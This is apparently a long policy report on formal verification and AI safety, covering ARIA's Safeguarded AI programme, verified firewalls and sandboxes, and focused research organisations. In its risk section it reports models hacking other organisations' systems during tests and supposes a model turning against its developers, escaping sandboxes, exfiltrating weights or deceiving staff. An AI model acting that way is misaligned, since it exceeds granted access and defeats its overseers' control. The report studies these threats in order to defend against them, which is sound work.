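Defenders of the approach answer that the model can be much smaller than Dickson supposes. In a forum discussion of the paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one of them explains that the model needs to predict only the variables in the specification. A model of an electricity grid, for example, has to predict how much electricity people will use, but not why they use it. This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, at least where engineers know which variables matter.

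Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest modelling people as free to do anything within a given range. The proof then covers every choice in the range, so nobody has to predict exactly what people will do. But a wide range makes useful plans hard to prove safe. If the grid model allowed any demand up to 40 GW, the operator would have to supply 41 GW to survive the loss of a 1 GW station, even on a night when demand was 30 GW.

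Another reply is that a guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a controller proven to meet its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 and the grid controller acts every five minutes. After a day, or 288 steps, the guaranteed probability is still about 97 per cent. After a year it is close to zero, so the proof no longer gives operators any useful assurance, though a blackout may still be unlikely. To keep the guarantee at 99.99 per cent for a year, they would need an ε of about one in a billion, and a few years of data could not show that a model was that reliable.

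Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup system if they diverge. This is their most convincing answer for the grid, where operators constantly measure frequency and demand and already have conventional controls. It works only if the monitor detects the error in time and the backup can still prevent harm, which it can't do once a virus has been released or people have believed a lie.

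Their most ambitious argument is that any AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must rely on accurate models of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might try. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form people cannot inspect.

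Finally, they argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom they thank for feedback on the paper, responds in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers studied the threats directly. Explicit assumptions help a regulator who wants to challenge them, but a proof adds little when those assumptions are the most doubtful part of the argument.

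The reply works for systems that people designed, measure well and can switch to a backup, and for narrower specifications. For example, a DNA synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens needs no model of the human body, and its theorem would have the same form as the message filter's. However, the synthesiser would not recognise a new pathogen. The reply fails for a general guarantee that an AI system will do no harm.

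Dalrymple came close to conceding this when setting the criteria for early applications. They favoured fields where scientists understood the main processes and where small errors in the starting data would not grow enough to make the forecast useless. Those criteria suit electricity grids but exclude much of what worries people about powerful AI, such as manipulation and new pathogens.

### Cancelling the machine-learning strand

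The programme had three strands, and ARIA changed all of them.

| | Plan of 2024 | Plan of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A platform for world models, specifications and proofs, mainly for physical systems | A broader toolkit that also covers software, hardware and scientific models |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation to adapt AI models to the gatekeeper | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
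| Applications | Electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and telecoms | Cybersecurity first |
| Hoped-for effect | Agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand attacks and accidents |

The machine-learning strand accounted for almost a third of the budget. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the strand's main phase was to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA had offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared proposals.

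In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably select none of the teams. The last four or five leading AI models had each been more capable than he expected, so he thought general models would soon gain many of the skills that ARIA was about to pay for. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply end the strand, and the chief executive soon agreed to end it.

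A year later, that forecast looks right about proofs. General-purpose AI models wrote most of the large software proofs of 2026 and some formal models of software. Dickson had expected AI to give major help with modelling only once it was superintelligent, which was too pessimistic for software. But the cancelled strand had other goals, including training controllers that performed well and came with a proven backup. Progress on software proofs is not evidence that general-purpose models will supply such controllers.

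ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had assumed high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available, and that AI progress had disproved this. This undermined the gatekeeper as a defence for society, because a company can put a gatekeeper around its own model but cannot make a criminal use one with a model that anybody can download.

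Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and aims for societal resilience instead. This goal is easier to reach in stages, because a verified component can protect whoever installs it even if nobody else does. The programme is still due to end in late 2027.

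### The tools

The programme's theorists are developing a common language for world models. A model of a power grid, for example, has to combine continuous changes in voltage, switches that are either on or off, random weather and perhaps a neural network. Engineers usually describe these in different mathematical languages, which makes it hard to prove anything about the whole. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended output as a single definition of the new languages, about as long as a dissertation. Ammann's most ambitious comparison is with the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's databases.

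A second group of projects is building a database for AI agents that write proofs. It would store programs and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, and could reject changes that lack a valid proof. For example, one agent might lower the safe capacity of a power line while another is proving that a plan respects the old limit. When their work is combined, the database should identify the limit that the plan now breaks. Ordinary version control would only show which lines of text conflict.

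The database would also store certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. A Lyapunov function is the standard example. Let x be the grid's deviation from its correct frequency, and suppose the controller reduces it by a fifth at each step, so the next deviation is 0.8x. Take V(x) = x². Then:

V(0.8x) = 0.64x² < x² = V(x) for every x other than 0

V falls at every step until the deviation disappears, so the grid is stable in this model. Nobody can find a function like V by hand for a large grid under a neural controller, but an AI system might learn one, and a small trusted program could check it. In April 2026, the ARIA-funded researchers Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers published work on building these functions for a whole system from its parts.

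Other teams are working on ways to help people review specifications, for example by showing them unexpected cases that a specification allows. Social scientists are studying who should decide which risks are acceptable.

### The verified firewall and other results

In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send commands over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet. The firewall would protect a connection between two known points.

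Its specification could be close to that of the message filter. Let D be the set of messages that the firewall passes on to a power station, and k a secret key that the station shares with its control room:

∀ m ∈ D : m carries a valid authentication code made with k

The proof would depend on the assumption that attackers cannot produce a valid code without the key. It would not need a world model of the grid, so most of Dickson's objection would not apply, but it would guarantee much less than a gatekeeper. The firewall would still deliver a harmful order from someone in the control room, such as an order to shut down the station at the worst possible moment.

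One project in the programme has since verified a firewall. The firewall will serve Dalrymple's purpose only if the companies that run critical infrastructure use it. In May 2026, Ammann still listed how to get verified software into everyday use as one of the programme's open questions.

ARIA opened a £20 million call for verified security software the same month. In a letter inviting applications, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann lists possible targets, including network protection, operating systems, browsers, the software that trains and runs AI models, and proof checkers. According to its *Funding opportunities*, ARIA plans to fund three to six teams with about £2.5–3.5 million each. They will work in eight-week sprints, and an independent red team will attack what they build. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the red team's budget at £2–3 million.

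The first round closed on 1 July. In early December ARIA had yet to announce the winners and said it would do so in the coming months, so the call had no published red-team results. A team that starts in January 2027 will have time for six full sprints before the programme ends.

The original applications strand produced preparatory work. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it operates. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes another project, which set out to develop test problems for AI agents that help balance the grid. Neither amounts to the proof of concept that ARIA promised in 2024.

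### Planning a fixed-term programme while AI advances

ARIA could cancel the machine-learning strand cheaply because it had paid only for proposals. If it had awarded the full £18 million at the start, it would have had to break a contract or spend two more years on skills it expected to get for nothing. ARIA is similarly cautious with the new projects, which run in eight-week sprints so that it can raise or lower its targets as models improve. The Lean organization made a similar change when it cut its planning period from a year to six months.

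Dalrymple expected better AI to make the tools more useful but a specially trained proof-writing model unnecessary, so the programme kept the tools. That is a sensible test for any part of a long programme, but passing it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the result. The record proofs of 2026 used Lean and Rocq, which already existed. ARIA's database does address a real need, since one attempt to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory. But it has until the end of 2027 to win users from established tools, and by then AI agents may be able to build much of the same infrastructure themselves.

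The new plan also leaves the programme's most distinctive idea untested. Finding out whether a grid operator would trust a proof based on a world model takes more than faster AI progress. Someone has to collect the data, agree on the model with the operator and run the controller next to the existing one. ARIA says it funds work that is unlikely to happen otherwise. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon already pay for verified software, so by that standard ARIA had more reason to fund the grid demonstration than verified software.

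The case for cybersecurity is that it is urgent and gives quick results. A red team can test a firewall within weeks, while a grid operator would probably want years of evidence before letting an AI controller make decisions. The programme had only about two years left when ARIA changed course.

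## How much AI risk would verified components remove?

Verified components can remove much of the risk from bugs in the software around an AI system, but little of other AI risks. The benefit therefore depends on how much serious harm would involve such bugs, which nobody can measure directly, and on what attackers do once the bugs are gone.

### Seven routes to serious harm

| Route | Effect of verified software | What remains |
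|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Narrows it | Bribed or planted staff, physical access, tampered hardware |
| Attackers use AI against infrastructure | Narrows it | Old systems, stolen passwords |
| An agent exploits a software flaw | Blocks it where the proofs apply | Unverified drivers, hardware, side channels |
| An agent misuses its access | Narrows it slightly | Every harmful act that the rules permit |
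| An AI system deceives or manipulates people | Leaves it alone | Nearly all of it |
| The operator uses AI to do harm | Leaves it alone | All of it |
| Developers never adopt the component | Leaves it alone | Every route above, at those developers |

**Theft of weights.** A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* warns of sophisticated nation-state hackers and of weaker groups that AI models will make more capable. Security Level 5 is the top of a scale for protecting AI systems. RAND's design for data centres at that level divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them through formally verified protocols and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction.

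A model still has to send out its answers, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in them. A verified limit on outgoing data would slow this down. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights fill one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and a server sends 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second at 4 bytes each. If a verified program capped the connection at that rate, a thief who controlled every outgoing byte would need 10¹² ÷ 4,000 = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years. With a thousand such servers, the same theft would take about three days.

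This kind of protection is therefore strongest in a small, closed facility. RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make the data centres it proposes unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Even in these facilities, a proof about software does not stop an employee who takes a bribe.

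**Attacks on infrastructure.** A verified component in a water plant or hospital is free of the bugs that its theorem rules out, so neither a person nor an AI system can exploit them. But an attacker with an operator's password can get in without a bug. AI companies run infrastructure too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to verify the software that serves language models to users. A flaw in that software could leak one customer's queries to another who shares the same graphics processor, or let an attacker shut down a service that businesses and governments rely on.

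Proof helps most against an agent that exploits software flaws, because the theorem can cover anything the agent might try. The protection doesn't extend to unverified code, such as an unverified graphics driver.

**Misused access.** *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) mentions disclosures that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked other organisations' systems during tests. Access that people had granted or left open played a part in most of the incidents described earlier. Verified permission rules can limit the damage by capping amounts and restricting destinations, but an agent can still do harm within those limits.

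**Deception.** A proof can make impersonation harder by establishing that a message carries its sender's valid digital signature, but it can't establish that the message is true. Keystone's specification has a similar limit. A language model computes each token as a mathematical function of its weights and the tokens before it, so the serving software has an unusually clean specification, but a server can meet it perfectly even when the model is writing a scam.

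Guardrails on the model itself may not fully close this gap. NIST, the US standards agency, reports a proof by Vassilev that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can get round them. The proof does not include a method for finding that prompt or an estimate of how long the search would take, so guardrails can still be useful. It also does not weaken the containment theorems, which already allow for the model doing anything.

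**Harmful use by the operator.** Verified software works equally well for an operator with bad intentions. A government that used AI agents to track dissidents would benefit from a sandbox that outsiders could not break into. The operator also controls the configuration and can usually remove any component that gets in the way.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that over some period an AI system has a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster through a software flaw, 3 per cent through misused access and 3 per cent through deception. These numbers are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. If the three routes are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

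1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97) ≈ 9.7%

If verified software closes the software route entirely, the total becomes:

1 − (0.97 × 0.97) ≈ 5.9%

The risk falls by 3.8 percentage points, or nearly two-fifths. It falls by less than 4 points because in some cases another route would have led to disaster anyway.

Real components would remove less risk. Suppose they remove 80 per cent of the risk from software flaws, but only in the half of deployments that adopt them. The remaining risk on that route is 4% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 2.4%, and the total is 8.2 per cent. Most of the theoretical benefit is lost, more through incomplete adoption than through incomplete proofs.

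The routes are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that can break out of a sandbox can probably also persuade someone to let it out. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a very capable model turns against its developers, and no risk otherwise. If it does turn, it has a 40 per cent chance of success through software flaws, 30 per cent through misused access and 30 per cent through deception. Each route has the same overall probability as before, but the total is now 10% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 7.1 per cent. Closing the software route lowers the total to 5.1 per cent, a reduction about half as large as in the independent case.

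### When the attacker changes route

So far we have assumed that blocking some routes to harm leaves the risk on the open routes unchanged. That is reasonable for accidents, since a careless agent that fails to crash one program won't then try to deceive an employee. But a foreign intelligence service or a scheming AI system might switch to an open route when another is blocked.

The next table shows what happens if some of the 4 per cent moves from software flaws and is split equally between the two open routes.

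| Share of the blocked risk that moves | Risk on each open route | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5.9% |
| A quarter | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Half | 4% | 7.8% |
| All | 5% | 9.8% |

If all of it moves, the benefit disappears. (The total even ends up slightly above the original 9.7 per cent, but only because two routes overlap less than three.)

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Attackers presumably started with the method that worked best for them, so they should do worse with another. If the model that has turned against its developers could make only one attempt before they noticed, it would choose a software flaw, which has a 40 per cent chance of success. With that route closed, its best remaining option would have a 30 per cent chance. This part of the risk would fall by a quarter, which is worthwhile but much less than "closing the route" suggests.

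Partial adoption limits the benefit in a similar way. If the proofs protect nine companies out of ten, they may prevent much less than nine-tenths of the theft, because a thief who would accept any leading model can steal from the tenth company.

Verified components look more useful when an attack requires several steps. To steal weights, an agent might have to trick an employee into running a program and then break the isolation around the weights. If each step has a 20 per cent chance of success, the attack has a 4 per cent chance, and blocking either step reduces it to zero. Verified components are therefore best placed at a point that many attacks have to pass through, and their benefit depends on whether such a point exists. There is one for weights in a closed data centre, but not for harmful ideas that a chatbot gives to millions of users.

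### Why proof could favour defenders

In ordinary software security, a defender has to find every serious bug and an attacker needs only one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program has 100 exploitable bugs and an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding any given one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the defender fixes 90 of them, the attacker's chance is still:

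1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Months of fixing bugs have barely reduced the chance that an attacker finds one. If better AI raises the chance of finding each bug to 50 per cent, the chance of finding at least one of the ten that remain rises to 99.9 per cent. A proof that the program has no bugs of this kind reduces that chance to zero, however good the attacker's tools become, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

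The strongest argument for verification as AI improves is that a proof about unchanged code stays valid, while patching becomes less reliable as attackers get better at finding what the patches missed. A commenter under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a related argument in reply to those who note how rarely industry has used formal methods. The commenter argues that much more powerful adversaries will soon make proof necessary, and that AI will make it feasible. The commenter also expects a very hard transition, possibly with loss of life, and wants engineers to design new systems to be verifiable.

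Defenders can also use AI systems they do not trust, because a proof checker can verify the result. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes ARIA's 2026 call for verified security software: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Attackers have a similar advantage, since they can test an exploit by running it. But an exploit stops working when someone fixes the bug, while a proof can protect every copy of a program for years.

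Formal methods can help before anyone finishes a proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model write a formal version of the company's software for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs, including errors in how simultaneous operations interact. The example shows that a developer can get useful fixes from formal methods with very little effort, though Tolmach and Klaus stress that it doesn't show the remaining code is correct.

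AI may also shrink the trusted base. Most of the proofs described so far assume that the processor works. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one formal-methods specialist, using consumer AI subscriptions, built a stack from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The work took five weeks and included some verification at every layer. Earlier verified stacks took expert teams years. The paper does not claim that others could repeat the result, and a chip with a verified design could still be faulty or deliberately altered in the factory. The project suggests that experts can now attempt far more, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary company can replace its processors.

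### Why the main danger may lie elsewhere

Sceptics can accept all of this and still expect a small effect on AI risk. An agent is useful because it can read files, spend money, change code and talk to people, so companies give it more access as it gets more capable. An agent can then do harm, by mistake or on purpose, with the access it already has. Breaking out of a sandbox would be harder and more likely to set off an alarm. If that is right, most of the danger will shift towards permitted access even if nobody verifies anything, and proofs that a sandbox is secure will address a shrinking share of the risk.

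Permission rules are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, so verified isolation makes strict permissions worth having. But it does not ensure that anyone will choose strict permissions, and a company under commercial pressure has reasons to choose looser ones.

The disagreement is about how often serious harm requires an AI system to cross a technical boundary. Stealing weights from a closed facility almost always requires this, while giving a minister bad advice never does. A funder who worries mainly about theft should therefore value verified components much more than one who worries mainly about persuasion, even if they agree on every fact about the proofs. The argument over world models also matters here, because a theorem about harm itself would cover misused access too, but only if its model of the world were accurate enough.

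### Old systems

The other main objection is that the most vulnerable software is the hardest to verify. Many government and financial systems run on COBOL, a programming language from 1959. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* explains that every COBOL vendor added its own extensions, so each version would need its own mathematical definition before anyone could prove anything about programs written in it. Researchers who tried to write such a definition in the 1990s said it covered only 40 per cent of the language.

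Owners often can't supply a specification either. Defense One (2025) reports that US defence agencies speak of a "software understanding gap", meaning that users no longer understand the parts of their systems. The people who wrote an old payroll or pump-control program may have retired decades ago. The title of Mike Dodds' essay for Galois, *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), sums up the difficulty. AI can read the old code and propose a specification, but the proposal will include the program's mistakes.

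Size adds to the problem. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates the cost of full verification from seL4, on the assumption that effort grows with the square of the code's length:

effort = 20 person-years × (lines of code ÷ 10,000)²

Verifying a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. Verifying the Linux kernel, which has about 40 million lines, would take 320 million person-years. Even a thousandfold speed-up would only reduce that to 320,000.

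These figures are too high as forecasts. They are extrapolated from a single project to one thousands of times larger, without allowing for the program to be split into modules, and they predate the large AI-written proofs of 2026. The formula is still a useful warning against treating Linux as just a larger seL4.

Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project with the AI company Math, Inc., using funding from RAND, to verify part of the Linux kernel. The part is the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up an encrypted connection between two computers, in Linux's version of WireGuard. The team wants to prove that the handshake follows its protocol and makes no memory errors. Its code has about 1,200 lines, or 0.003 per cent of the kernel. The choice is sensible because attackers can reach this code over the network, but success would leave nearly all of Linux unverified.

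*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how proof protects a few critical components, such as kernels, compilers and cryptography, while most of the software around them ships unverified. Whether that is enough depends on how well the verified components can confine the rest. On test drones running seL4, the verified components kept the aircraft flying after attackers had destroyed the camera software. But an old hospital system with no internal boundaries has no obvious place for such a component.

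### Verified software that nobody uses

Even excellent verified software can fail to spread. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, few people use it, and the unverified alternative, OpenSSL, remains far more popular. One reason is that programs call the two libraries differently, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch. CompCert, the verified C compiler, can produce slower programs than other compilers because some of the optimisations they use haven't been verified. The layout of machine-generated code can also be an obstacle, as it was when Firefox adopted HACL*, a verified cryptography library.

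AI makes some of these problems easier. It can help adapt a verified library so that programs can call it exactly as they called the old one, and it can prove further optimisations correct. It helps less when a hospital delays even critical security updates because it cannot interrupt its work. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* singles out industrial control systems and the software used by small banks and hospitals, because their makers lack proper incentives to harden them. It proposes that philanthropists pay to train many more experts and to increase the number of critical systems each expert can secure.

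In *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026) want mathematical verification to become a national mission. Public money would help most where a system's owner bears only a small part of the harm when it fails. An attack on a water company, for example, costs the company some revenue but leaves a whole city without water. But a subsidy for writing proofs won't help these systems unless it also pays for installation, staff training and later repairs.

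Repairs to software that people already use are the easiest improvements to spread. If the developers of a popular library accept a fix found during verification, users get it with their next update. Although the fix alone doesn't give them the full guarantee, they don't have to change supplier or know that a proof exists. Fixing bugs that AI systems find while attempting proofs therefore provides more of the near-term benefit than the theorems do.

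### Could a trusted sandbox make people less careful?

A safety measure can backfire if people respond to it by taking more risks. A company with an ordinary sandbox might test a dangerous agent on made-up data and keep it away from payment systems. After buying a "formally verified" sandbox, its managers might connect the same agent to real accounts, even though the proof covers isolation and does not cover payments.

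The invented numbers from earlier show how much extra risk would cancel the benefit. With software flaws closed, total risk falls from 9.7 to 5.9 per cent. If the company then gives the agent enough new access to raise the risk of misuse from 3 to 6.9 per cent, the total is back where it started:

1 − (0.931 × 0.97) ≈ 9.7%

At 8 per cent, the total would be 10.8 per cent, and the company would have been safer without the sandbox. The number of deployments also matters. If a verified sandbox cuts the risk of disaster in each deployment to a fifth but leads companies to run ten times as many, the expected number of disasters doubles.

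The words "formally verified" make this mistake easy. Keles is very optimistic about formal verification but doesn't feel much confidence when told a system is verified, because verified systems can still have bugs. A manager without that expertise is more likely to take the words as a promise that the whole product is safe. Even a specialist company can encourage too much trust, as Succinct did when its announcement about SP1 Hypercube overstated how many instructions had complete proofs.

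The argument is weakened by the incidents of 2026, in which developers gave capable agents broad access with no verified sandbox. Companies do not appear to be waiting for proofs before they take risks. If commercial pressure drives most of that access, a proof will add little to it, and verified isolation will mostly reduce risk that companies would have taken anyway. The danger is greater for decisions that depend on safety evidence, such as whether a regulator approves a model or a developer runs an agent that it considers likely to attack its own systems. In those cases, the people deciding should set the agent's permissions as if the sandbox had no proof.

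## Which verified components suit a team with a fixed lifespan?

Of five components that a temporary team might build, a filter on an AI agent's outgoing network traffic fits best. The work has a clear end point, and much of the software it would build on already exists. It may also be too small to need its own organization.

### How a focused research organization works

Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the focused research organization, or FRO, in 2020. A year later Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, the non-profit behind most FROs so far. According to *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025), an FRO usually has 10 to 30 full-time staff, a budget of $20–50 million and a lifespan of three to seven years. Convergent Research's *About us* page reports almost $400 million raised for almost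 a dozen FROs, or roughly $35 million each.

FROs are meant for tools and datasets that a whole field needs but nobody has a reason to build. University labs depend on publishing papers and rarely employ enough engineers. Companies can afford the engineers but can't easily profit from something they give away. In the Federation of American Scientists interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone adds that a proposal probably shouldn't become an FRO if an existing institution could do the work with more money.

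Marblestone and colleagues list nine FROs and what they had produced by autumn 2025. EvE Bio had released the largest public dataset on how approved drugs interact with human receptor proteins. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute, which wants to make protein analysis of single cells 100 times cheaper, could process 27 times as many samples together as before. Dragonfly, which plans to map faint matter in the universe, had a working prototype telescope. These are real products, though several of the organizations were still well short of their goals, as expected partway through. The people who run the scheme wrote the list, and they don't compare the results with what universities or companies would have done with the same money. Rodriques himself calls the model an experiment at an early stage.

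The founders say they began with milestones like those in defence contracts, with numerical targets set years ahead, but found that nobody could forecast the right ones. They now keep a fixed long-term aim and revise the nearer goals several times a year. They also say that some scientists struggled to make quick decisions, release imperfect work or manage a growing staff, and that teams working at speed found it hard to raise more money halfway through. A successful prototype did not attract users by itself, so each FRO now recruits a committee to help attract them.

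Milestones should be less of a problem for a verified component, because the team can decide on the final theorem in advance even if it cannot predict the steps toward it. Finding users will be just as hard, as the verified encryption library miTLS showed.

### From Tech Labs to X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has adopted a similar model on a larger scale. It previewed the scheme as Tech Labs in December 2025 and launched it as X-Labs in May 2026, with $1.5 billion over ten years. Each team first gets up to $1.5 million for 9 to 12 months of planning. A team that passes a review can then get up to $50 million a year for two to three years, with a possible renewal. NSF pays only for milestones it has accepted. Teams must control their own budgets, hiring and intellectual property, and should be able to make decisions in days. In its slides, NSF (2025) envisaged one or two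 full-scale teams per topic, with 10 to 50 members each.

Verified software is a poor match for the X-Labs scheme at present. None of the five topics that NSF has announced covers it, and the rules exclude technologies that already attract substantial investment from industry, as AI-written proofs now do. Funding a bounded deliverable also means choosing the product first, whereas Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, tells Ruiz (2026) in *A New Model for Science Funding* that he was drawn to the idea of betting on teams rather than projects.

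X-Labs has no results yet. NSF scheduled the planning phase for its scientific instruments topic to start in November 2026 and the full-scale work in August 2027. FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* defends the scheme but acknowledges its critics. Pierre Azoulay of MIT doubts that government money is the right way to expand independent labs, and others worry that such teams will not answer to the public.

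In Britain, Convergent and ARIA invited proposals in fields that included mathematics for safe AI, received nearly 100, and chose five teams for a six-month residency. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) introduces the two focused research organisations that followed, neither of which works on AI safety. One has £7 million to model ecosystems, and the other has £14 million to map connections in living brains.

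### Why a few leads can direct many engineers

In most research, a lead has to judge every result personally, which limits how many people one lead can supervise. A fixed specification removes much of that work.

Suppose one module of a network filter reads the destination from each packet, a small unit of network data. The lead writes a contract requiring the module to take a packet's bytes and return the destination, or an error if the packet is malformed. One engineer writes the module and proves that it meets the contract. Another engineer writes the module that compares destinations with the approved list, relying only on the contract. Neither has to understand the other's code. The lead doesn't have to read either proof, because the proof checker will reject a bad one. The engineers can also be AI agents.

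Dividing the work can also reduce it. In *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025) describe splitting LionsOS, the operating system built on seL4, into simple modules with verification in mind. If effort grows with the square of a specification's length, as Heiser reports, a 5,000-line specification takes 25 times as much work as a 1,000-line one. Five independent 1,000-line specifications take only 5 times as much, plus the work of fitting them together.

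This way of working fails when a contract turns out to be wrong. Everyone who relied on it may have to redo their proofs, and only someone who understands the whole system can write the replacement. Some properties also depend on every module. For example, no engineer can establish alone that a system leaks nothing through timing, because every module affects the processor's caches.

Review is harder to divide than proof because reviewers have to know how the contracts fit together, so it isn't enough for a lead to give each contract to a different person. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI agents take over the proofs, and ARIA is paying for tools that would let a small human team direct many agents. Until those tools exist, extra agents will mostly add to the backlog of work awaiting the leads' review. Assuming a careful reviewer reads 50 lines a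 day, a 5,000-line specification would take 100 working days. The 26,000 lines behind Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal would take 520 working days, or more than two years.

*The Great Refactor* (2025), a related proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calls for a $100 million focused research organization (FRO) that would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust. It identifies the same limit, with human review rather than translation as the main bottleneck.

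### Six tests for a bounded deliverable

The troubles of seL4, Lean and Safeguarded AI suggest six things to ask about a component before a temporary team starts building it.

1. Does it have a checkable finish? An outsider should be able to tell when the work is complete, ideally because a proof checker has accepted a theorem agreed in advance.
2. Is its interface small and stable? If the component connects to other software in many ways, or the connections keep changing, its proof will need repairs soon after the team has gone.
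3. Can the team state its assumptions? Users need a list of what the proof takes for granted that they can compare with their own machines.
4. Is there a committed user? This means an organization that has agreed to install the component and help write its specification, which is a much stricter condition than general interest.
5. Is there a maintainer for afterwards, with the skill and money to repair the proof?
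6. Is it unlikely to appear anyway? A company might already plan to sell it, or the next AI models might make it easy to produce.

A funder can prevent some failures by signing up a user or paying a maintainer before the work begins, but it cannot shrink the interface of Linux or stop Amazon from selling a rival product.

| Candidate | Checkable finish | Small, stable interface | Stated assumptions | Committed user | Maintainer afterwards | Unlikely to appear anyway |
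|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for AI evaluations | partly | no | partly | partly | no | no |
| Outgoing-network filter | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| Verified proof checker | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Library of reviewed security specifications | partly | partly | yes | partly | no | yes |
| General proof library | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

"Partly" under "committed user" means that organizations clearly need the component but none has agreed to install it.

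### Sandbox for AI evaluations

An isolation theorem lets the team check when part of a sandbox is finished, but no standard defines everything an agent must be unable to do, so people could argue indefinitely about whether the whole sandbox was complete. The interface is the worst problem, because agents expect an ordinary Linux system with hundreds of system calls, and some need graphics processors. The team could list its assumptions about the main processor, but for a graphics processor it would have to assume that the firmware and a large, unverified driver are correct, which no user can check.

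Organizations that test AI models need better isolation, and the incidents of 2026 have made them aware of it. But a company that can rent verified isolation has little reason to maintain an independent version. AWS already offers its isolation engine to customers, and a temporary team would struggle to match Amazon's access to the hardware. The team would do better to build on that engine, for example with a tool that checks a test environment's settings before each run.

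### Outgoing-network filter

The theorem about a filter concerns packets and a list, so a proof checker can determine whether the work is complete. The interface is two network connections and the list. The basic IPv4 packet layout dates from 1981 and is very stable by computing standards. The assumptions resemble seL4's and fit on a page.

No testing organization has promised to use such a filter, but one potential user is Trustworthy Systems, the seL4 group at UNSW. According to its *TS News*, the group hopes to protect its own network with an seL4-based firewall. That would give at least one group with the right skills a reason to maintain the proof.

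Other teams might verify such a filter first. An ARIA-funded project has already verified a firewall. Trustworthy Systems' *PISTIs-V* describes a German-funded project, led by the company PlanV, that aims to extend seL4's verification to all of LionsOS. A new team should reuse whatever it can from both. But neither project is designed for AI evaluations, and someone would still have to agree on the rules with testing organizations and get the filter installed. Better AI models will make the proof easier to produce, but those two tasks would remain.

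### Verified proof checker

A proof checker is a nearly ideal project for a team with a fixed lifespan. The work is done when the team proves the soundness theorem, the checker's input is a file of definitions and proofs, and every Lean user benefits. Lean now ships with Breitner's verified checker, con-leche, alongside its official checker, which remains unverified. Lean's developers are therefore the natural maintainers of con-leche.

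In 2025, before con-leche existed, a verified checker would have been the strongest candidate. A second team would now mostly repeat Breitner's work, and the remaining gaps, such as Lean's unverified compiler, are on Lean's roadmap. This should worry anyone planning a five-year project, because a component that seems unlikely to be built without the funder's support can be built by someone else a year after the grant is signed. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning strand for a similar reason.

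### Library of reviewed security specifications

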